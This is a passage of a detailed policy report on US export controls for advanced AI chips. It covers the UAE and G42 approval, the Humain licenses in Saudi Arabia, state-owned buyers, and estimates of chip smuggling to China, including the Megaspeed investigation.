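Enforcement may still be harder than under a license. The supplement does not require G42 to report its customers or the location of its chips, although the November 2025 license reportedly did and the data center VEU program requires such reports. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and can ask G42 for the information the company has volunteered to provide. BIS can also refuse to renew G42's approval in April, which probably gives G42 a stronger reason to cooperate.

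### Why the UAE

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) and in the rule itself. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also cited the UAE's own export controls and its promise to match its spending on AI data centers at home with investment in American ones. That promise is part of the May 2025 framework, and the supplement does not make the approvals depend on it.

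BIS puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The figure probably includes money promised but not yet spent, because the UAE announced a plan in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years.

The war seems to have determined the rule's timing. According to the Wall Street Journal, Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials had sought chips for years and approached the White House directly after the fighting began. They pointed to India, which the United States had named a major defense partner in 2016 and later given better trade terms. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba (2026), noted in his statement welcoming the rule that only one other country has that status.

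India is an imperfect precedent for the UAE because it had joined three of the four multilateral export control groups before BIS moved it into A:5 in 2018, while the UAE belongs to none of them. In BIS's country table, the UAE's only mark in Group A is under A:5.

The military reasons support easier access to drones and spare parts better than unlimited access to AI chips. A country can be a reliable ally against Iran and still run data centers that Chinese intelligence can break into. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research institute, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help with Iran did not show that it could "keep a data center secure". BIS cites the UAE's export control system as evidence on diversion, but it published no assessment of G42's security.

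### Senator Warren's objections

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision corrupt on the day BIS announced it. In the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she cited the sale of 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, to Sheikh Tahnoon. Entities linked to the sheikh bought the stake four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The public learned of the sale a year later. Warren said Trump had personally gained $263 million from it.

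In a second transaction, which World Liberty announced in May 2025, MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, in this case one dollar. The issuer can keep the interest on the dollars buyers pay for the tokens until someone redeems them. At 4%, the interest on $2 billion would be $80 million a year. BeInCrypto incorrectly describes the $2 billion as an investment in World Liberty.

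Warren's July statement does not mention the stablecoin, but *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a ChinaTechNews repost of a CNBC report, says the stablecoin is why she called the rule corrupt. Her staff had made that objection in a separate report published by the Senate Banking Committee. That report also says the Trump family's entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front from the sale of the World Liberty stake.

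The payments and the chip approvals came close together, but the timing does not prove that the payments secured the approvals. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the payments had influenced it, and the UAE's support in the war could also explain the timing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that he had not discussed the UAE's export restrictions with World Liberty or the president's family. He did not answer whether Lutnick had, according to a letter published by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026). The letter put the same question to Lutnick and requested the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls. It wrongly describes countries in D:3 and D:4 as subject to US arms embargoes, which are the basis for listing in D:5.

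Warren's other objections do not depend on anyone having acted improperly. In an August letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she wrote that past administrations had reserved Group A for members of the multilateral export control groups, and that the UAE had long been a hub for smuggling controlled goods to China and the rest of the Middle East. She overstates the first point, since Taiwan is in A:6 but belongs to none of the export control groups. However, A:6 brings fewer benefits than A:5, and BIS did not explain why it had not put the UAE in A:6.

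Warren also cited Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which reports that the administration ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department. Politico cited five people, three of them former officials who knew of the staff reports. Warren asked for any analysis the department had done of the risk that Chinese military or intelligence agencies would gain access to G42's chips. Such an analysis would do more to settle the security question than further detail about World Liberty's finances.

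### The replies

The White House denies any conflict of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes the defense that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children. This only partly answers the charge, because he can still benefit from the trust, and his sons Donald Jr. and Eric helped found World Liberty.

On security, the administration relies on the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. Core42 goes further and argues that the rule will strengthen AI security. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the decision "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42's argument is reasonable if the prospect of becoming American leads G42 to accept American owners, auditors and tracking systems. But G42 already has the access without having made these changes, and BIS has given up the license conditions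 it could have used to require them.

### The campus at the end of 2026

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. In late October 2026, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, 200 megawatts would hold about 70,000 B300s, and the full 5-gigawatt campus about 1.75 million.

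The war has made the campus a riskier investment. Iranian forces struck data centers in the UAE and Bahrain early in the conflict and threatened Stargate UAE in a video. Leber and colleagues modeled a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs, excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Before the war, the UAE had a small advantage in speed. Connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months there, compared with 24 in the United States.

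G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to export AI services from the campus, which means many of its customers would be abroad. The April deadline may affect only part of this plan. If G42 loses its status, OpenAI and Oracle can still receive chips for Stargate UAE under their own approvals, which do not expire, as long as G42 is not a consignee or end user. G42 would need licenses for the chips it wants to own and run for its own customers.

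## Buyers owned by or tied to governments

The rule for the United Arab Emirates lets a ministry in Abu Dhabi receive AI chips without a license, but not a corporation that the same government owns. The chip rules rarely make this distinction elsewhere. In Riyadh, a Saudi ministry, the national oil company and a family-owned start-up all need a license for B300s because Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, while similar buyers in Paris ordinarily don't need one. State ownership has more influence on how BIS reviews an application than on whether a license is required. It matters most after delivery, when the government that owns the chips may also control the police and the courts.

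### Five kinds of buyer

| Buyer | Example | Does the tie to a government create a license requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry or army | Saudi Ministry of Interior | Only for a few countries' armed forces and security agencies |
| State-owned company | Saudi Aramco | No, unless the state is in D:5 or is Macau |
| Company held by a sovereign wealth fund | Humain | No, unless the fund is headquartered in D:5 or Macau |
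| Private company led by officials or a ruling family | G42 | No |
| Foreign cloud company hosting a government's work | Amazon in Riyadh | No |

The armies of certain countries face the strictest rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, in its December 2024 text, covers military users from Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela "wherever located", with separate provisions for Belarus and Russia. Another rule covers military intelligence in most of the same countries and in those in Group E, such as Iran. The bureau defines military intelligence as any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard. Neither rule covers Saudi Arabia, India or Malaysia, so the Saudi army is not a "military end user" in this legal sense.

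A seller may still need a license because of how the army will use the chips. Because Saudi Arabia is in D:4, the EAR requires a license for any item that the seller knows will help to develop long-range missiles or drones there. That includes a gaming card, which an ordinary Saudi buyer could receive without a license.

Other parts of the EAR treat governments as a separate kind of buyer. For example, a license exception for cybersecurity tools in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) excludes most sales to a "government end user" in any D group country. The AI chip rules have no such category. Adding one would change little in Saudi Arabia, where every buyer already needs a license, but it would make a difference in Kenya, where the interior ministry can buy B300s as freely as a university can.

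BIS applies the headquarters test to state-owned companies and companies held by sovereign wealth funds. A Chinese state fund's subsidiary in Norway therefore needs a license, but a Saudi or Singaporean fund's subsidiary there does not.

The headquarters test does not depend on who chairs the company, so Sheikh Tahnoon's position at G42 did not create a license requirement. BIS could still consider his position when reviewing G42's applications. Saudi Arabia's Humain belongs in two rows of the table because a sovereign wealth fund controls it and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and the company.

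When a government rents computing from a foreign cloud company, BIS reviews the cloud company. A Saudi ministry that rents chips from Amazon does not receive them, so it needs no license, although Amazon's license could limit what Amazon may rent to it. The United States keeps more control over buyers like Amazon than over the other kinds, since it can subpoena Amazon's records and prosecute its executives. BIS also seems to have been more comfortable with these buyers. According to American Bazaar, Microsoft obtained a license for the UAE about two weeks before G42 received its first large license.

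### Humain's license

The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centers and develop AI models. That month Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. The first phase would use 18,000 GB300s, which combine the B300 with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor.

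Humain then had to persuade the US government to allow the sales. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

On November 19, the Commerce Department approved sales to Humain and G42. Its short *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* is the main public record of the terms. The table also includes details reported by the press and Humain.

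| Term | Who stated it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s | Commerce Department | How BIS converts other chips into GB300s |
| "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | Commerce Department | What the requirements are |
| No purchases from Huawei | Humain's chief executive | Whether the license requires it, and whether it binds Humain's owners |
| A dollar invested in the United States for each dollar of chips | Press reports | When Humain must invest, and what counts |

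The amount of computing power Humain can buy could depend on how BIS interprets "equivalent." If BIS converts by TPP, the license covers 1.89 billion TPP, enough for about 31,300 of AMD's MI355X chips but only 13,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. If BIS counts chips instead, Humain could get 2.6 times as much computing power by waiting for Rubin.

The Commerce Department also said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". This suggests that the department announced the approval before settling every detail of the security terms. In a January memo for the Middle East Institute (2026), Mohammed Soliman, who supports the sales, asked the department to publish the terms. He wanted public standards for site security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries, so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to build.

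### From 35,000 chips to 600,000

On the day of the approval, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for up to 600,000 chips over three years. The license covers less than 6% of that number. But the plan includes data centers in the United States as well as Saudi Arabia, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Humain needs no export license for chips that stay in the United States.

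Humain's first Nvidia chips arrived in late December 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that by the end of August 2026, AMD's MI355X chips were also running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". Neither report gives the number of chips delivered.

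American companies have several different roles in Humain's plans:

- **Amazon** is to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, according to TechAfrica News (2025). This is more than four times what BIS approved for Humain itself.
- **xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, plans a data center of at least 500 megawatts with Humain, to train and run its Grok models.
- **AMD** has a $10 billion agreement with Humain to supply chips for 500 megawatts over five years, according to Fortune (2025). It has also formed a joint venture with Humain and Cisco, whose first project is a 100-megawatt data center.
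- **Qualcomm** has agreed to supply two of its own AI chips.

In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller, more definite plan for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. Installation was to begin in the last quarter of that year, with larger deployments from mid-2027 (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). An unnamed American customer is to get 50 of the 84 megawatts (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

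The 27,000 chips would fit within the 35,000 that BIS approved in 2025 if they were GB300s and included the 18,000 from Humain's first phase. If they are in addition to those 18,000, the total is 45,000 and Humain needs another approval.

Humain's finances also suggest that it will grow more slowly than its headline plans imply. In November, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). About $293 million is for chips that will use 25 megawatts, and about $373 million is for grid connections that could eventually supply 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The October plan implies about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, so 25 megawatts is enough for roughly 8,000 chips. Buying grid equipment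 first is sensible because it needs no BIS license and will outlast several generations of chips.

### Who owns Humain

At the start of November 2026, Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain for about $2.6 billion in cash and some of its own AI and digital assets. The Public Investment Fund kept 51%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The Saudi state owns more than 80% of Aramco directly, so the same government controls both of Humain's shareholders.

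This complicates a popular explanation of why Humain wants outside investors. Soliman said in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) that Humain was seeking them partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's, since Saudi Arabia is not in Country Group A:5. Humain is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amin has said he wants to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, although Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) notes there is no definite timetable. But the largest new owner so far is another Saudi state company.

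Even a wholly American company needs a license to put B300s in Riyadh, so having American investors would not be enough to free Humain from that requirement. Humain needs BIS to write it an exception, as BIS did for G42. American shareholders might make an exception easier to get, but BIS approved G42 without requiring them.

As of December 2026, Humain therefore still depends on individual licenses, while G42 can order without one until April 2027. Other companies in Saudi Arabia also need licenses, whoever owns them. One is DataVolt, a Saudi company that plans to export computing services from a $1 billion data center at Neom, a new city on the Red Sea (*Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, Martin, 2026). Tenants that bring their own chips to a Saudi data center need licenses too. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up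 to 50 megawatts of a 360-megawatt campus that Humain is building at Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The first part should open in late 2027. If Nebius installs its own advanced chips there, it will need a license even though its headquarters are in the Netherlands.

### Other state-backed clusters

G42 is the closest comparison to Humain, since it received a license of the same size on the same day. It has been more open than Humain about how it would comply. In AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said that a "Regulated Technology Environment," a compliance system it had developed under Commerce Department guidelines, would govern its use of the chips. The main difference now is that G42 does not need a license, while BIS can still add conditions to each new license for Humain.

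Qatar has followed the Saudi model. In December 2025 its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, which announced a $20 billion data center venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Qatar is also in D:4, so Qai needs licenses for chips it installs there, even with a Canadian partner.

The Indian government helps pay for computing power but doesn't own most of the hardware. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private cloud companies buy and run the chips, and the government pays part of the bill for start-ups and researchers it approves. The program offered about 38,000 chips by late 2025, slightly more than BIS had approved for Humain. The government would have to go through a private operator to use the chips itself.

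India is in A:5, so these purchases ordinarily need no license. Because the United States trusts the country as a whole, it never had to negotiate security terms for the program, and it has fewer ways to influence how India uses the chips than it has in Saudi Arabia. BIS also knows more about 35,000 chips in Riyadh than about a similar number in Mumbai and Chennai.

### What a government gains by holding the hardware

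A government that owns a data center can decide whose work runs first. It may normally leave this to the market, and Humain has good reasons to keep its foreign customers happy. But in a war or a shortage, the government could reassign chips used by a foreign start-up to its own defense ministry. Aramco already expects to use Humain's infrastructure across its industrial operations.

Any government can also pressure a private operator. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the United States can order companies to put defense contracts first. State ownership makes such pressure easier because the government can replace the managers instead of passing a law or going to court. It also makes the order harder for outsiders to detect, since a change in priorities inside one company leaves no public record.

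Seizure is a more extreme possibility. In 2017 Saudi authorities detained dozens of princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel and released most of them after they agreed to hand over assets. Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that some of the companies they handed over went to the Public Investment Fund. Saudi police could also physically seize a foreign cloud company's servers in Riyadh, though such a company is much better protected than those businessmen were, because seizing Amazon's servers, for example, would cause a crisis with the United States.

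To reassure foreign customers, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law in April 2025 that would allow another country's law to govern the data in some data centers. The draft would address unwanted access to data, but the buildings, electricity supply and chips would remain under Saudi control.

The chips are also useful for military and intelligence work. A B300 does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3, so 35,000 of them could in theory repeat that training in about a day and a half. In practice it would take longer, because training never scales perfectly across so many chips, and it would also require data and skilled staff. Even so, Humain's first license alone could support a national program to train capable models.

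A government may not need to train a model for surveillance. It can use an existing one to transcribe phone calls, recognize faces or search through years of messages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* has specific licensing rules for devices that intercept communications, but it treats an AI chip that analyzes the intercepted calls only as an advanced computing item. Saudi Arabia's interest in such information is well established. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent, after prosecutors said he had passed on private information about critics of the Saudi government.

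### What Washington can do after delivery

Inspections are the most direct check. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that it would be easy to verify where the chips were, because a rack of AI servers weighs about two tons and an inspector can count the racks. Counting is a good way to detect large-scale smuggling from a known building, but it doesn't reveal how the chips are used. The same racks can run a bank's customer service or a secret police database, and inspectors would need usage records, which the operator keeps, to tell the difference.

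American officials also need the host government's cooperation to visit a buyer. A government that wants good relations with Washington may help expose misconduct by a private company, but it has less reason to help when it owns the buyer and the misconduct would be its own. A refusal would at least be a warning, and BIS could respond by withholding the next license.

Limits on transfers still apply after the sale, but they have the same weakness as in the UAE. Humain would need a license to hand 5,000 chips over to the Saudi interior ministry, but it ordinarily wouldn't need one to rent the ministry those chips, unless the confidential license terms forbid this.

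Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on rented computing power also applies to later holders of the chips. A ministry that had seized a data center would legally need a license before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but a government willing to seize the data center would probably not apply for one.

Refusing Humain more chips is the strongest tool, because its plans depend on purchases it has not yet made. Hancock reported in September that the company wanted 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and Arab News reported 3 gigawatts in November. By the estimate in Soliman's memo, a gigawatt needs about 500,000 chips, so the smaller target would take about 950,000, and the 2025 license covers less than 4% of that. The chips Humain already has will also be slow compared with newer ones within a few years.

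The threat weakens as the buyer accumulates chips, and carrying it out would also hurt the United States. Stopping deliveries to Humain could leave an American customer without its 50 megawatts, and would set back any American partner that relies on Humain's data centers. Soliman told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments, so cutting off either company would be a diplomatic decision as much as a regulatory one. In November 2025 the crown prince also promised to raise planned Saudi investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion, and a president who wants that money will be reluctant to cancel a license over a missing report.

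**Withholding parts and support** would weaken a large cluster gradually. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse licenses for replacement chips and restrict some technical help. BIS (2024) proposed controlling more of the support that Americans give to certain foreign military and intelligence users, even when no goods are transferred. But an operator can take parts from idle machines and keep using the software it has, so a government could probably run a shrinking cluster for years without the manufacturer's help.

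Penalties work well against companies that need American banks, suppliers or investors, and Humain needs all three. State ownership does not fully protect a company from prosecution. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act did not shield Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from criminal prosecution, although it left other immunity arguments to the lower courts. BIS could also put Humain on the Entity List, but that would hurt its American partners too. Penalizing the Saudi government would be a political decision. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion, but it would have difficulty carrying out those threats against a close military partner.

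### The case for selling to states

Soliman makes the most detailed argument for the Gulf sales. He sees competition with China as a "compute marathon" in which the side with more computing power does better, and he thinks the United States can expand its total by building with partners abroad. Approved data centers in the Gulf would also give American companies a base for serving Asia and Africa. He argues that other countries would choose American technology over Chinese technology if Washington offered clear terms.

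Humain's choice of suppliers supports part of this. Its known chip agreements are with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, and Amin gave up Huawei before the license arrived. More than half of the capacity in the October 2026 plan is for an American customer, which should add to the computing power that American companies can use. It also means the Saudi government benefits less from the chips than the size of the license suggests.

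The tie to American technology is weaker for AI models than for hardware. Fortune reported in 2025 that Aramco, which now owns nearly half of Humain, had spoken publicly about using models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. It could run a downloaded DeepSeek model on American chips without a license under the November rule, because running the model gives DeepSeek no computing power. Amin's promise about Huawei equipment does not cover Chinese models, and the Commerce Department's statement mentions neither.

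It is also uncertain whether Saudi Arabia would have bought Chinese chips instead. Sacks and other officials have warned that refusing sales would leave the market to Huawei. But Huawei could not meet demand even in China, so a refusal would probably have delayed Humain more than it helped Huawei. The officials' argument will become stronger if Huawei starts exporting in large numbers. A country that had already built its data centers around American chips would then find it more expensive to switch to Huawei's.

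### The case against

Critics worry about both China and the buyers themselves. Fortune reported that some national security experts were concerned about Humain because Saudi Arabia has defense technology transfer agreements with China. The Huawei promise only partly answers this concern. A Saudi agency could use American chips to train a model or improve a weapon, then share the result with China without any Chinese company receiving or renting a chip. The EAR might control some of the resulting technology, but an inspector counting racks would not detect the exchange.

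The concern about these buyers is that computing power strengthens governments that citizens cannot remove. Human Rights Watch argued in a 2024 report that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has enormous personal control over the Public Investment Fund, with little transparency, and that the fund has helped facilitate human rights abuses. Humain's status as a company is therefore less reassuring than it would be in a country with independent courts and a free press. If the crown prince wanted to use Humain's chips against dissidents, neither of its shareholders would be likely to stop him.

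The public terms of the license do not address this risk. "Security" in such agreements usually means protecting the chips and models from outsiders, and the Commerce Department's statement does not mention the Saudi government's own use of the chips. BIS can act on the problem, since its policy is to consider human rights when reviewing most license applications. In January 2025, it also included respect for human rights in its standards for approved data centers. BIS has not said what it concluded about Humain.

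The American customers are a partial safeguard, because a data center full of xAI's or Amazon's work has less capacity left for a secret police program, and foreign staff might notice one. But this safeguard covers only the capacity those companies use and run. The remaining 34 megawatts in the October plan would power about 11,000 chips, more than enough for surveillance.

Publishing the security terms, as Soliman requested for the benefit of investors, would help settle much of this disagreement. If the license forbids Humain to serve the Saudi security services and requires it to report its customers, the critics' case is considerably weaker. If the license only requires fences, guards and a ban on Chinese equipment, it protects the chips from most outsiders but not from misuse by Humain, their owner.

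## Diverted chips and enforcement

If the Malaysian company gets its license, BIS will still need to know that the 2,000 B300s stay where the license allows. Diversion can also involve chips that needed no license, for example if a Japanese company buys them legally and resells them to a buyer in Shenzhen.

### How chips leave the authorized chain

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to manufacturers that build them into servers. The manufacturers sell the servers to cloud companies and other users, sometimes through several distributors. Nvidia knows its direct customers well, but it knows less about who buys the servers after several resales.

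Typically, a company outside China orders the chips in its own name for someone in China, as Grunewald and Fist (2025) describe in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The buyer may be a shell company or a real distributor or cloud company. The first delivery can look lawful, but a later sale or shipment takes the chips to China. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) has also traced restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

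Selling these chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes, so dealers there can advertise openly. Chinese AI companies may also rent diverted chips at home. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers that a drone distributor bought from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings, which Grunewald (2026) discusses in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

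### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a direct count. The three best-known estimates use different units and cover different periods:

| Source | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 | 2024 |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Through 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis | Chips that use more than 1.5 gigawatts | Not stated |

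Grunewald and Fist started from press investigations and a search of three Chinese websites. They found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who gave their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every seller had the average stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). Grunewald and Fist then modeled the whole market, mainly by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each.

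The listings are imperfect evidence because some may be fake, as the authors warn, and several sellers may be advertising the same stock. The authors also point out that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than the region's AI companies could plausibly need. That is poor evidence of smuggling because the figure is based on where Nvidia sent its bills. Nvidia told investors that goods shipped to Singapore brought in less than 2% of its revenue.

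Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways and combined the results. The first follows the CNAS method of counting sellers in China. The second starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports describe as having left the authorized supply chain. Epoch AI lowered this number to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases.

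The last step, dividing by the share of diversion that is detected, affects the estimate most. If 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reductions and investigators and reporters detect 80% of diversion, the true total is about 190,000. At 25%, Epoch AI's median assumption, it is 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the reported chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

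SemiAnalysis published its 1.5-gigawatt figure on November 12, 2026. The figure comes from a commercial model that tracks where AI chips are made and sent, and the public article gives no range, time period or calculation. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted it into "up to 1.5 million" chips, but the one kilowatt this allows per chip is too little to cover a data center's networking and cooling as well. 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.1 million H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, or 500,000 B300s at 3 kilowatts each, which do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 1.1 million H100s. Either way, the figure falls within Epoch AI's range, though it may cover most of an additional year.

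In December, Nanos and colleagues published supporting trade data. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. The figures differ because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figure. SemiAnalysis estimates the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary servers.

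The customs category includes ordinary servers, and an average price cannot show which chips were inside or whether BIS had licensed them, so SemiAnalysis goes too far in calling these public sources "infallible". Juniewicz, also of Epoch AI, draws a more careful conclusion in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

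Epoch AI's range is the most useful of the three estimates because anyone can check and change its inputs. At its median, smuggled chips would account for about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Even its lower bound, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is several times the number of licensed H200s that Chinese internet companies appear to have received in 2026.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, quickly became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. It rented chips located in the region to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. US officials suspect that it also sent chips to China.

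By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to press reports that Grunewald collects. The Chinese company Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited its Singapore office found two employees. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were in China, the headquarters test would have required a license for all of those chips.

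The Department of Justice (2026) published the official account in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

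The transfer of the Megaspeed investigation from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department is in dispute. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the Commerce investigation then stalled. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) reports Commerce's reply that it acted "strictly by the book". *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked Commerce on November 19, 2026 about Nvidia's influence.

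In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

The case became a public scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), and the press reported that US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia opened an investigation on November 8, and he resigned on November 12. Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed his resignation was directly tied to smuggling,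 but gave no direct evidence. The board reinstated him on November 23, saying that, based on US government input, his return posed no national security risk (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026).

In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. On December 3, he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips out, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He admitted "leakages" to China but denied that Megaspeed was responsible for any (Toh, 2026, *Singapore Highlighted in US Senate Grilling of Jensen Huang*). Elizabeth Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).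 The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve its records.

The main claims have very different support:

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed | Established by its own statement |
| Megaspeed bought about 136,000 chips | Reported in the press, and Nvidia's audit started from a similar total |
| About 50,000 chips were missing | Nvidia could not find them in 2025 and later said it had found nearly all |
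| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Alleged; Megaspeed and Jensen Huang deny it |
| Nvidia interfered with the Commerce investigation | Alleged by unnamed officials; Commerce denies acting improperly |
| Nvidia broke the law | No public charge; a Justice Department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026) |

Megaspeed faced no public charges as of December 1. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that the company was not on the Entity List on November 10. Nvidia could settle much of the dispute over the missing chips by publishing how many it found at each site, with serial numbers that BIS could check.

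### Two prosecutions

The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations since the Trump administration took office. According to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), prosecutors in at least four of these cases describe much the same route, which relies on shell companies and false paperwork.

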